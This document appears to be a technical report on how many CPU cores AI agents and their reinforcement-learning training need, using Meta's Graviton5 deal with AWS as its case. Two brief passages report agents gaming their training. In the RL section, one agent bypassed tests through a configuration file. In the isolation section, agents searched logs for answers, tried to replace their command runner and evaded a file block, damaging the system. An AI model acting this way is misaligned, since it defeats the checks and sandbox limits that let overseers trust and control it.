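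Coding agents are closer to what Amazon had in mind when it announced the deal, and several groups have timed them. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 144 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems. It used Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the team's own GPU, for the other 111. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also used Claude Code, but with two mid-sized open models and five sets of tasks, two of which involved software engineering. Choi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet and ran the tools on a rented virtual machine.

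| Coding test | Model ran on | Tools ran on | Tools' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, first machine | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 64-core Intel server CPU | 25–38% |
| Raj and colleagues, second machine | Nvidia H200 | 72-core Nvidia Grace | up to 65% |
| Choi and colleagues | Google's cloud | 24 virtual CPUs (AMD) | 39% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Haiku | Anthropic's cloud | 24-core Intel desktop CPU | 20%, without start-up |
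| Zheng and colleagues, GLM | Local GPU | 24-core Intel desktop CPU | 35%, without start-up |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two Nvidia H100s | Intel server CPU | up to 18% |

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, individual tasks varied widely around the averages, with tools taking between 0% and 86% of the time. Most of the tool time went on terminal commands. Running tests took the largest share of that time, at 73% with Haiku and 45% with GLM.

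The lowest figures come from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They gave models a sandbox and asked them to solve problems in maths, physics, chemistry and medicine, answer questions about long documents, and follow detailed writing instructions. They timed four models on a single Nvidia DGX server, which handled 64 queries at once. Running commands in the sandbox took 1.9% to 3.5% of the total time.

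The models did use their sandboxes, and between 37% and 51% of the text in each session came from them, as command output or file contents. But the work was light. A model might search a document for a word, or write a short program to count the characters in a sentence. Each sandbox needed about 200 megabytes of memory at its peak, while some of Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks needed 2 to 4 gigabytes. An assistant that answers questions for users of Meta's apps could easily be more like these agents than like a coding agent, and its tools would then need very little CPU time.

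### Why the results differ

The choice of task explains much of the difference. With the same harness and GPUs, Yuan and colleagues found that tools took 2% to 4% of the time on data-analysis questions and as much as 29% on GAIA, a set of general research questions that often require web searches. The share also depends on the software around the model. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several popular frameworks for building agents and found that tools took roughly 22% to 43% of the time.

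Start-up time can change the result even more. Zheng and colleagues found that, over the whole life of a task, the model took 40% to 45% of the time, the tools 13% to 24%, and starting the container and the agent 31% to 48%. Start-up and tools together took 55% to 60%, the figure the paper emphasises. But most of the start-up time was spent changing the ownership of files in container images of up to 17 gigabytes. An operator can avoid much of this by keeping sandboxes ready or restoring them from saved copies, so the 20% and 35% in the table are a better guide for a well-run service.

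Researchers also disagree about what counts as tool time. Choi and colleagues separated the time agents spent waiting for other companies' web services from the time tools ran locally. Web-search agents spent 49% of their time waiting and 10.5% running local tools. Yuan and colleagues counted web searches and downloads as tools, so their 29% for GAIA includes waiting that needed hardly any CPU. They also counted subagents, which are agents started by another agent, as tool calls, although a subagent spends much of its time running a model on GPUs. On GAIA, one model's subagents ran for an average of 15 minutes each.

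However, these studies count work done by the GPU server's host CPU, such as tokenising, as model time. Chung and colleagues tested how much this matters by sending GPU servers a steady stream of long requests, then timing one extra request while they varied the number of CPU cores. With five cores for four GPUs, the CPU stayed near full load for up to 100 seconds while the GPUs were often idle. In some tests the extra request timed out at 200 seconds. The GPUs' calculations took almost as long with many cores as with few, so the delay came from the CPU and from GPUs waiting for one another.

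All of that would look like a slow model in an agent's logs. A faster tokeniser helped, but in one test the first token still took 2.1 times as long with few cores as with plenty. Most of this work runs on host CPUs, not on separate servers like the ones Meta is renting.

### Faster models raise the tools' share

Suppose an agent's model runs for 60 seconds and its tools for 40, so the tools take 40% of the time. A model three times as fast would need only 20 seconds, which would cut the whole task to 60 seconds and raise the tools' share to 67%. With the fifteenfold speed-up that OpenAI achieved using Cerebras accelerators, the model would need four seconds and the tools' share would be 91%, but the task would still take at least 40 seconds however fast the model became.

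Raj and colleagues' results from two machines show this effect. The model took 88% of the calculator agent's time on the machine with the slower GPU and 77% on the one with the faster GPU. Tools took between 25% and 38% of the coding agent's time on the first machine and up to 65% on the second. The machines also had different CPUs, so the faster GPU may not explain all of the difference.

In a cleaner test, Choi and colleagues recorded a model's responses to coding tasks from SWE-bench, then replayed them at full, half and a third of the original speed, varying the number of cores available to the tools. New tasks arrived every two seconds. At the original speed, going from two cores to eight cut the average time per task by a factor of 1.88. At a third of that speed, the factor was only 1.09. Slower responses spread the tool calls out, so fewer competed for the cores at once. Extra cores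 are therefore more useful to a company with fast models.

But a higher share doesn't mean more CPU work per task. In the example, the tools run for 40 seconds with either model. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that real agents behave in much the same way. Tasks averaged 5.8 minutes and used 13.2% of a core with Haiku, compared with 10.8 minutes and 7.6% with GLM. Multiplying time by CPU use gives roughly 46 core-seconds (seconds of one fully busy core) per task for Haiku and 49 for GLM.

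A company therefore needs more cores for a faster model only if its agents do more work as a result, which may well happen. In the example, an agent that starts a new task as soon as it finishes the last one would complete 60 tasks an hour instead of 36, and would need two-thirds more CPU time. Users may also give an agent more to do when it answers quickly.

### Why a 40% share isn't 40% of a core

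A tool can run without keeping a core busy, such as when it is downloading a package, reading a disk or waiting for another program. In Choi and colleagues' coding tests, tools took 39% of the time, but agents used only 22% of one core on average. At the other extreme, agents that searched documents on their own machine spent 62% of their time on tools but used 86% of a core, because some of them ran two searches in parallel.

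A single agent gains little from having several cores. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's responses to 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. They replayed the responses on an Intel desktop processor, changing one processor feature at a time, and subtracted the time the model would have taken. Going from one core to four made the median task at most 5% faster, evidently because most of an agent's commands run one after another.

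Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz helped more. That should make pure calculation more than twice as fast, but the median task became only 1.15 times as fast. Changing the memory speed made almost no difference. The simplest explanation is that the tools spent much of their time waiting, although the researchers also found signs of delays in the processor's caches.

Agents need spare capacity because their demand comes in bursts. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports measurements from more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, which were idle most of the time but had sharp peaks in CPU use during tool calls. *TideSand* (2026) points out that a single tool call can need several cores, and that many agents calling tools at once can slow one another down even on a machine that is only moderately busy on average.

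Agents can slow one another down even when each has its own core. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents on eight cores, the median task took about 20% longer than it did for one agent on one core, probably because the cores share a cache and a connection to memory. A faster clock also helped the eight agents more than it helped the single agent, making their median task 1.34 times as fast. An operator that wants its agents to respond quickly therefore can't plan to keep every core fully busy.

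### How many cores would Meta's agents need?

A rough estimate requires three numbers:

**cores = sessions running at once × average busy cores per session ÷ target utilisation**

Suppose a company runs 100 million agent sessions a day, each lasting ten minutes. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so about 694,000 sessions run at once on average. If each session keeps half a core busy, and the company targets 50% utilization to leave room for bursts, it needs 694,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or about 700,000 cores, which is less than 2% of 40 million.

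These inputs are illustrative and don't come from Meta. Half a core may be a high estimate. Zheng and colleagues measured 13% of a core with Haiku, which would bring the total to about 180,000 cores. Choi and colleagues measured 22% in their coding tests, which would bring it to about 310,000. Agents that search large document collections would need more, about 1.2 million cores at 86% of a core.

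To reach 40 million cores, the company would have to multiply its original estimate by 58. The table shows some ways to increase it.

| Sessions a day | Length | Cores per session | Utilisation | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 minutes | 0.5 busy | 50% | 0.7 million |
| 100 million | 10 minutes | 2 reserved | Not shared | 1.4 million |
| 100 million | 50 minutes, mostly waiting | 2 reserved | Not shared | 6.9 million |
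| 1 billion | 10 minutes | 0.5 busy | 50% | 6.9 million |
| 100 million | 1 hour | 4 busy | 50% | 33 million |
| 1 billion | 1 hour | 0.5 busy | 50% | 42 million |

More use of agents is the most obvious way Meta could come to need tens of millions of cores. Its apps reach billions of people, so a billion sessions a day is conceivable if agents become a routine part of those apps. But most of those sessions would have to be long and full of tool calls, because a billion short questions with a web search each would need far fewer cores than a billion hours of software engineering.

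Each agent could also use more cores. The row with four busy cores might describe an agent that runs several subagents in parallel, each with its own tests. Four cores is far more than any single agent used in the measurements, but developers who want to finish long projects quickly have good reason to build such systems.

The two rows with reserved cores show how idle cores could increase the total. If each sandbox reserves two cores, the company pays for them even when they are idle. In the 50-minute session, the company also keeps the sandbox while the agent waits. The agent is active only 20% of the time, as in Chang and colleagues' median session. The number of sessions also varies through the day, and if the busiest hour had twice the average, the company would need nearly 14 million cores for the 50-minute session row.

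An operator is unlikely to waste that much for long, because it can let sandboxes share cores. *TideSand* describes software that does this without slowing them down. The savings can be very large. In the system that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses to train agents, about 90% of sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026).

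Memory may limit the number of agents more than CPU use does. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a machine with 128 gigabytes would have room for only 32 to 64 of their coding agents if each had enough memory for its peak, and that those agents would use less than 36% of its 24 cores. An M9g server has 4 gigabytes of memory per core, so an agent with 4 gigabytes reserved would take up one core's share even if it kept only 13% of a core busy. Servers with 40 million cores would therefore have enough memory for about 40 million such agents at once, though they could run about 150 million at 50% CPU utilisation if memory were not a limit.

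The memory limit is less certain than it looks. Zheng and colleagues calculated it from agents that ran one at a time, and they assumed that every agent always needed its peak memory, although the peaks lasted only a second or two. Choi and colleagues ran many agents at once. The average peak memory of their coding containers was at most 156 megabytes, and the first limit they reached was the CPU in one set of coding tasks and disk speed in another.

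*SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes a production cluster for coding agents, research agents and video generation. The cluster has nearly 1,000 GPUs and one million CPU cores according to the paper's summary, or "several million" cores according to its introduction. Even the lower figure is about 1,000 cores per GPU, over a hundred times the four to eight that Chung and colleagues recommend as a minimum inside a GPU server. Forty million cores would equal 40 such clusters at the lower figure, or perhaps ten at the higher one.

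The cluster shows that an operator may install many more cores than an estimate based on busy sandboxes would suggest. But the number installed doesn't show how many cores agents need, because some may be idle and others may run some of the cluster's AI models.

The estimate covers only the programs that agents run in their sandboxes. Meta would also need cores for the databases and search indexes that its agents consult, and for the software that receives and tokenises their requests. Training agents takes additional sandboxes. But agents like the ones in these studies would have to run at an enormous scale for their sandboxes to fill 40 million cores, so Meta probably either expects its agents to do far more work than today's agents do or plans to use many of the cores for something else.

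## Why does training agents need CPUs as well?

When Amazon announced the deal, it listed "frontier model training" among CPU-intensive agentic workloads. It also wrote that GPUs remain essential for training large models, so it can't have meant that CPUs do the main calculations. The description fits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it according to the results. An agent runs real programs in every attempt, and those programs need CPUs. But many attempts can share one core, so training alone probably wouldn't use tens of millions of them. Only Amazon has suggested that Meta will train agents on Graviton.

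Developers usually train a large model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic. CPUs can help prepare the text beforehand. *InfiX-V1* (2026), InfiX AI's report on its own model, describes software that extracts the main text from web pages and discards poor-quality ones. In post-training, developers adapt the model to particular kinds of work, often with reinforcement learning. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was more precise than the announcement when he discussed the deal on an earnings call a few days later, naming reinforcement learning as one of the workloads driving demand for CPUs (Amazon, 2026).

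### One round of reinforcement learning

In each round of training, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, the model attempts tasks, programs score the attempts, and GPUs update the model. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon does this with coding tasks.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The training program starts several attempts, called rollouts, and gives each one a sandbox containing the faulty code. The model works through the task as it would for a user, and its commands run on the sandbox's CPU cores. When an attempt ends, the training program copies the agent's changes into a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there. Using a clean sandbox makes cheating harder, because one earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests.

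Amazon's team uses group relative policy optimization, which compares attempts at the same task. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The standard version subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The GPUs then adjust the model to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the comparison provides no training signal, although the CPUs have done just as much work.

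Developers repeat this on a large scale. Amazon's team created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. DeepSeek's system, DSec, handles about 3 million sandboxes a day on one group of nearly 160 servers. A single job can request up to 32,000 of them. DeepSeek also uses the sandboxes to test its models, and its agents build new training tasks in them.

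DeepSeek now runs the program that controls each attempt on CPU servers too. DeepSeek often interrupts GPU jobs to make better use of its GPUs. When the controlling program ran on the GPU servers, each interruption stopped the program, and DeepSeek had to recover its progress from a log of commands. Now the CPU servers keep the attempt's whole state until the GPU job resumes.

### What happens when sandboxes are slow?

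In the simplest design, the GPUs can't update the model until every attempt in the round has finished, so one slow sandbox can hold up all the GPUs. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed such rounds while training a model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs and 128 attempts per round. A normal round took 366 seconds on average. Generating text took 54% of that time, updating the model 23% and setting up the sandboxes 15%.

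Rounds in which sandboxes failed took 513 seconds on average, and setting up sandboxes took 78% of the time spent on attempts. The usual causes of very slow starts were many servers downloading software at once and too many containers starting on the same machine. Failures occurred about once in ten rounds in the team's production system, which would add only about 4% to total training time. Ordinary delays also add up, because making all the agents wait for the slowest sandbox before each new step lengthened the attempts by up to 21%.

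Gao and colleagues' system, RollArt, runs sandboxes on separate CPU clusters and lets each attempt continue at its own pace. It also updates the model while new attempts are running, so the model learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. Each round took about half to three-quarters as long as it did on the systems they compared it with. Some of that gain came from other changes, such as matching each task to the most suitable type of GPU. The team, which includes researchers at Alibaba, ran RollArt for a week on a cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs.

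Amazon's team also updates the model while other attempts continue, but the GPUs that do the updating still spent 65% to 78% of their time waiting for finished attempts in three sets of production runs. Yan and colleagues traced the delays using one of those sets and three controlled experiments. Getting a sandbox for an attempt accounted for at most 0.9% of the time. Getting a fresh one for scoring took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running one set of tests took 8% to 11%. Much of the remaining wait was probably for the model to generate text, since sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for that.

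Amazon's team then tried keeping scoring sandboxes ready. The typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the sandboxes reserved almost two and a half times as much CPU time, and the team found no lasting increase in training speed. It therefore starts sandboxes on demand by default.

The choice of sandbox can also affect how long tasks take. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same commands in single containers, a commercial sandbox service, containers managed by Kubernetes (a program that distributes containers across servers) and cloud virtual machines. They excluded the time a model would take. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included copying a code repository, applying a fix and running tests, the slowest took about 1.9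 times as long as the fastest.

The researchers, who work for the sandbox provider Daytona, found that an attempt with 150 commands took 23.4 seconds with the fastest option and 42.5 with the slowest. Over a million attempts, the difference comes to 5,316 hours of sandbox time. If each sandbox used two Graviton5 cores at Amazon's list price, that extra time would cost only about $520.

Delays cost much more when GPUs have to wait. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in their production runs. A company therefore has good reason to pay for spare CPU cores that keep its GPUs busy, even if those cores are often idle.

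### How many sandboxes can share a core?

Operators can also overcommit the cores to make better use of them, which means allocating sandboxes more CPU capacity in total than the servers have. This works because few sandboxes need their full share at the same moment. DeepSeek's sandboxes are mostly idle, and a sample of 198 at Amazon used an average of 10.5% of the CPU capacity they had requested.

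One group of DSec servers has about 30,000 cores and runs about 380,000 sandboxes at its peak, or nearly 13 per core. The table shows how many cores the same number of sandboxes would need under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sandboxes per core | Cores for 380,000 sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Two cores reserved for each sandbox | 0.5 | 760,000 |
| One core reserved for each sandbox | 1 | 380,000 |
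| Five sandboxes per core | 5 | 76,000 |
| M9g servers, with as much memory per sandbox as DSec | 6.5 | 58,000 |
| DSec at its peak | 12.7 | 30,000 |

Overcommitment therefore cuts the number of cores needed by a factor of about 13 compared with reserving one core per sandbox, or 25 compared with reserving two. Meta might not save quite as much. DSec has about 250 terabytes of memory for its 30,000 cores, twice as much per core as an M9g server, so memory would limit M9g to about half as many sandboxes per core. The cores in DeepSeek's test servers can also run two threads at once, which Graviton's cores can't.

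AWS launched a service in November 2026 that runs each sandbox in its own small virtual machine, with a limit of five sandboxes per core, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers on one server but only 800 of these small virtual machines, or about 17 containers and 4 virtual machines per core.

The stronger isolation can be worth the extra cores. DeepSeek found agents searching log files for answers and trying to replace the program that ran their commands. After DeepSeek blocked access to some files, one agent tried to bypass the restriction with a low-level file operation, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Another crashed the server's kernel just by searching every file from the top directory down.

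Crowding also slows programs down. In DeepSeek's tests, a chess program took 45% longer per move when other sandboxes used half the server's capacity. Giving the chess program priority and keeping other work off the cores it was using reduced the slowdown to 17%. Such slowdowns could distort training if they make a correct program exceed its time limit and fail its tests.

Amazon's team doesn't overcommit its servers. Its system, Sandman, has run up to 11,858 sandboxes at once, but each had only a tenth of a virtual CPU and 128 megabytes of memory. Together they needed fewer than 1,200 virtual CPUs, so the peak is a better measure of how many sandboxes Sandman can manage than of how much computing they need.

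Yan and colleagues' experiments with ordinary sandboxes are a better guide. Their training runs with 16 GPUs ran 128 attempts at once, each with two virtual CPUs, which works out to 16 virtual CPUs per GPU. If Meta used 100,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning at the same ratio, it would need 1.6 million Graviton cores without overcommitment, or about 63,000 at DSec's density. Even without overcommitment, Meta would need 2.5 million GPUs to fill 40 million cores.

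The number of GPUs is only an illustration, and scoring sandboxes would add to the totals. The ratio of cores to GPUs also depends on the model. Amazon's team trained one with 35 billion parameters. A larger model would probably need more GPUs for the same number of attempts, so it would need fewer cores per GPU.

### Why rent CPUs for training?

Demand for sandboxes comes in bursts. Amazon's team created an average of 1.8 sandboxes a second in one set of runs, but when two runs started together, requests reached 132 in a second. A company that owned enough servers for its busiest moments would leave many of them idle the rest of the time.

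DeepSeek deals with this by running its steady workload on its own servers and sending some new sandboxes to rented cloud virtual machines when those servers are more than 80% busy. In one group of servers, 200 rented machines take about 30% of the overflow at peak times.

The rented machines can be some distance from the GPUs because little data passes between them. Each exchange between the model and a sandbox carries only a few kilobytes to a few megabytes, according to Gao and colleagues, while a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 61 gigabytes. The model's parameters have to travel between GPUs after an update, but the sandboxes never need them. InfiX AI keeps its sandboxes and GPUs on separate networks, with a program that passes requests between them.

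Delays matter less in training than when a user is waiting for an answer. An extra 100 milliseconds per command would add 15 seconds to an attempt with 150 commands. That would be about 1.4% if the attempt lasted 17.4 minutes, as DeepSeek's typical container does. The GPUs can work on other attempts during the delay.

The software that sandboxes use is harder to move. DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 130 terabytes of software and saved files in one week. DeepSeek keeps 30 terabytes of this in the cloud, enough for 70% of its container tasks, and runs the other tasks on its own servers. Meta would also need copies of its training environments in AWS data centres.

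Bursty demand favors renting by the hour over a multiyear contract. If Meta has to pay for its Graviton cores even when they are idle, it will have the same problem as a company that owns its servers. It could reduce the waste by using the cores to serve agents when people are active and to train agents at quieter times.

### Does Meta train agents on Graviton?

Neither Meta nor any independent source has confirmed that Meta uses the Graviton cores to train agents. In its announcement, Meta described agents that "reason, plan, and execute complex tasks", which could cover both training agents and running them for users. Bloomberg's example of AI work for such chips was answering queries, which isn't training.

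The most direct evidence that training was part of the reason for the deal is Jassy's comment on the April earnings call. He said that the growth of post-training and inference "pulls heavily on CPUs" and added, "That's why Meta chose Graviton." However, Jassy was speaking for Amazon, the seller, and gave no details of Meta's plans. Some coverage of Bshara's CNBC interview also mentions post-training, but he was speaking for Amazon too.

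Amazon's later statements leave open whether Meta will train agents on Graviton. When Graviton5 went on general sale in June 2026, Amazon (2025) updated its original article about the chip to say that processors for agents must handle "large numbers of concurrent environments" and keep accelerators busy. That describes reinforcement learning well, but it also fits agents that work for users, and Amazon didn't specify which Meta would run. In July, Amazon said post-training, reinforcement learning and agents' use of tools were increasing demand for its ordinary cloud computing, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* and Fortune (2026). This is evidence that AWS customers train agents on CPUs, but not that Meta is one of them.

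Amazon's own team wasn't using Graviton for this work in October 2026. The cluster that ran Sandman's sandboxes had 378 CPU servers, all with Intel processors. Yan and colleagues don't explain the choice, but Amazon may have chosen Intel because many ready-made coding environments are for x86, and it would have to rebuild them for Arm.

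## Is Graviton5 well suited to running agents?

Graviton5 is a good chip for agents' sandboxes, but mostly for reasons that would make it good for any work made up of many small, separate programs. In independent benchmarks, it performed about 30% better than Graviton4 and also beat Intel's Granite Rapids processors, but it trailed AMD's EPYC Turin. Amazon launched it in December 2025 as a chip for databases, games and analytics, but was calling it "purpose-built" for agents by the time the company announced the Meta deal.

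### How Amazon got to 192 cores

Amazon was the first giant cloud company to deploy its own CPUs successfully, according to Wong and Patel. Graviton2 had 64 Arm Neoverse N1 cores, each slower than an Intel core of the time, so AWS offered heavy discounts to persuade customers to adapt their programs. Graviton3, which AWS previewed in late 2021, also had 64 cores but used a much larger core design, and Graviton4 had 96 cores. By December 2025, Graviton had supplied more than half of AWS's new CPU capacity for three years in a row, according to Amazon.

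Graviton5 doubles the number of cores again. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes it with a 3-nanometre process, and the chip has 172 billion transistors. The cores are spread across several pieces of silicon in one package.

| | Graviton4 | Graviton5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 96 Neoverse V2 | 192 Neoverse V3 |
| Clock speed | 2.8 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| Private cache per core | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared cache | 36 MB | 180–192 MB |
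| Peak memory bandwidth | 538 GB/s | 845 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per core | 5.6 GB/s | 4.4 GB/s |

Amazon has not stated the size of the shared cache. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon unveils 192-core Graviton5 CPU with massive 180 MB L3 cache* arrived at the often-repeated 180 MB by multiplying Graviton4's 36 MB by Amazon's "5x". Wong and Patel give 192 MB, and 中华网's *亚马逊AWS Graviton5处理器全面可用，代际性能提升25%* (2026) cites the analyst Ian Cutress for the equivalent figure of 1 MB per core. The larger number fits Amazon's statements better, because Amazon also says that each core has 2.6 times as much shared cache as in Graviton4. The ratio is 2.67 with 192 MB and 2.5 with 180 MB.

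The memory figures in the table assume 12 channels, each carrying 8 bytes per transfer at the memory's rated speed. Graviton3 already supported DDR5, the current standard for server memory, though Wheatley calls Graviton5 the first of the family to do so. Graviton5 raised the memory speed from 5,600 to 8,800 million transfers a second.

Sources disagree about how many PCIe lanes Graviton5 has to connect the processor to storage and network cards. Wong and Patel count 64, down from 96 on Graviton4, while Cutress counts 96. Each new lane is twice as fast, so even 64 could carry a third more data than Graviton4's 96.

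### What many small sandboxes need

Graviton5's most obvious advantage is its number of cores. Most of an agent's commands run one after another, so an operator gains more from using the cores to run many agents at once than from combining them on one task.

Each Graviton core also runs only one thread. On a processor that runs two threads per core, programs from different sandboxes can share a core and its private cache at the same time. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, and Wong and Patel describe how a program on one thread could piece together data from the other. Cloud providers rushed to turn off the second thread, which reduced performance by up to 30%. Graviton avoids that particular problem, although sandboxes still take turns on a core if the operator assigns several to it.

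The larger shared cache is probably the most useful change for agents. Fetching data from memory is much slower than reading it from a cache, and many sandboxes running at once can push one another's data out of the cache. Adiletta and colleagues found that agents began to slow one another down when four ran on four cores, and that they were sensitive to the speed of the shared cache and the links between cores. They also cite a test in which eight coding sandboxes ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had its own 16. Nobody has yet established which part of the hardware caused that slowdown.

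Memory bandwidth is a weaker point. It rose by 57% while the number of cores doubled, so each core's share fell by about a fifth. The cache makes up for some of this by reducing how often cores need to access memory. Memory speed has little effect on a single agent, but it might slow down 192 busy sandboxes.

Storage matters because sandboxes often spend longer loading software than running it. The ordinary M9g instance has no local disk and reads its files over the network. Its largest size has 100 gigabits a second of network bandwidth, according to AWS, or about 65 megabytes a second per core. If every core fetched a different 17-gigabyte container image, the largest in the coding tests described earlier, at the same time, the downloads would take more than four minutes. The M9gd adds up to 11.4 terabytes of local solid-state storage, about 59 gigabytes per core, which would let an operator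 keep frequently used images on the server.

After the cache, the feature Amazon promotes most often is up to 33% lower latency between cores. This helps a database or a large parallel program, whose threads constantly exchange data. It should make little difference to separate sandboxes, which rarely communicate with each other.

### Nitro and the network between servers

The Nitro cards in AWS's servers handle network traffic, remote disks and virtual machines, which leaves nearly all of the 192 cores free for agents. But AWS has used Nitro for years in its Intel and AMD servers too.

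Graviton5 servers add the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart. Its developers used formal verification to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Amazon plans to let customers inspect the code and the proofs. Stronger isolation is valuable when agents run code that nobody has checked, but Meta may not benefit much. If it rents bare-metal servers and runs its own virtual machines on them, Meta's software has to keep the sandboxes isolated from each other.

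The Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) is AWS's fast network connection between servers. It reduces delays by letting programs send data without going through the operating system at every step. Amazon calls it "essential" for Meta's agents because large tasks have to run on many processors in coordination, but that seems exaggerated. A sandbox exchanges at most a few megabytes with the model at each step and rarely needs to contact another sandbox. EFA is more useful for simulations or AI models that run across several servers and constantly exchange results between them. According to Haranas, when AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, praised EFA at re:Invent in December 2026, his example was running AI models on GPUs.

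### From preview to re:Invent 2026

The M9g and M9gd instances became generally available on 10 June 2026. The C9g instances, for compute-intensive work, followed on 30 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *New instances bring AWS' Graviton5 CPUs to high-performance cloud workloads* (2026). AWS extended M9g and M9gd to Ireland, Singapore, Sydney and Tokyo on 3 September, according to its *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd instances are now available* (2026).

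At re:Invent, AWS introduced more Graviton5 instances. One type has up to 600 gigabits a second of network bandwidth and uses a new generation of Nitro card, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. That bandwidth would cut the worst-case downloads above to about 45 seconds, but AWS (2026) lists the same bandwidth for a Graviton4 instance. Other new types offer up to 120 terabytes of local storage or 3 terabytes of memory. Dotson names data warehousing, databases, vector search and chip design as their uses. Agents rely on vector search, which finds documents by meaning, but the other uses are conventional.

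### How fast is it?

Amazon claims that M9g instances deliver up to 25% better computing performance than their Graviton4 equivalents, with gains of up to 30% for databases and 35% for web applications and machine learning.

Amazon's 25% figure comes from comparing instances, and a customer who moves from one generation to the next would normally keep the same number of cores. Tom's Hardware calls the figure conservative for a chip with twice as many cores, but if it were for whole chips, each new core would be more than a third slower than an old one, despite its higher clock speed. A full Graviton5 chip should therefore do about two and a half times as much work as a full Graviton4, provided the work divides evenly among the cores.

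The hardware-testing site Phoronix reports in *Graviton5 CPU Benchmarks* an average gain of 30% over Graviton4, slightly more than Amazon claimed. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one extreme result from dominating. The gain is roughly what one would expect from the design. The clock is 18% faster, and Arm claims that the V3 core is 9% to 16% better than the V2 on general cloud work. If Arm measured both cores at the same clock speed, the two improvements together would give a gain of 28% to 37%.

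AWS also publishes results from customers. KBR, an engineering company, measured a 19% gain in image processing. Honeycomb, which monitors other companies' software, got 36% more work from each core, and HubSpot's database queries took 45% to 60% less time. Databases gained the most, perhaps because they benefit from the bigger cache as well as the faster cores. AWS chose which customers to quote, so these results probably make the chip look better than it is.

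The customer closest to Meta's case is Tacnode, whose platform supplies data to AI agents. On Graviton5, its throughput rose by 20% to 30% for most tasks, and the slowest responses for the most demanding tasks took less than half as long. But Tacnode tested the database that agents consult, not the sandboxes in which they run code.

A faster core helps a sandbox less than these numbers suggest, because tools spend much of their time waiting. If Graviton responded to clock speed as the Intel desktop chip did in Adiletta and colleagues' tests, its 18% faster clock would speed up tools by about 3% for one agent and about 6% for eight. The newer core and larger cache would add somewhat to that speedup. Meta would gain more in capacity than in speed, since a core that finishes its calculations sooner is free for another sandbox.

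### Was it "purpose-built" for agents?

When Graviton5 launched on 4 December 2025, Amazon's press release promised the best price performance for "a broad range of workloads". The accompanying article listed real-time games, databases, analytics, application servers and chip design as demanding uses but did not mention agents. AWS (2025) described the M9g as "general purpose". TechRadar's *AWS Graviton5 is its most powerful and efficient CPU to date* reported that the chip was for databases, analytics and application servers.

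The Meta announcement in April called the same chip "purpose-built" for the work that agents create. Amazon's June update to its December article repeated the phrase, but the original text below it still listed games and databases. AWS's sales material never fully adopted the new description. *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026) lists application servers, gaming and caching first, then adds that the instances also have the performance agents need.

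A server chip takes years to design, so Amazon's engineers must have settled Graviton5's core count and cache size long before the Meta deal. They may have had some AI work in mind. According to Wong and Patel, Amazon planned to use Graviton5 as the host CPU in its AI servers, with one chip for every four Trainium3 accelerators. That would justify Amazon's claim that the chip keeps accelerators busy, but Meta is paying to run agents, which is a different job.

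So "purpose-built" is best understood as marketing, but that doesn't count against the chip. Agents run compilers, tests, databases and web servers, which general-purpose CPUs are meant to run.

### The alternatives

AMD is Graviton5's strongest competitor, judging by tests on AWS. Phoronix's *Graviton5 Outperforming Intel Xeon Granite Rapids But Falls Short Of AMD EPYC* compared the three companies' chips on rented AWS servers, and AMD's performed best. AMD says AWS's M8a instances, which use its Turin chips, run at up to 4.5 GHz and have up to 192 virtual CPUs, so Meta could have had faster cores from the same cloud provider.

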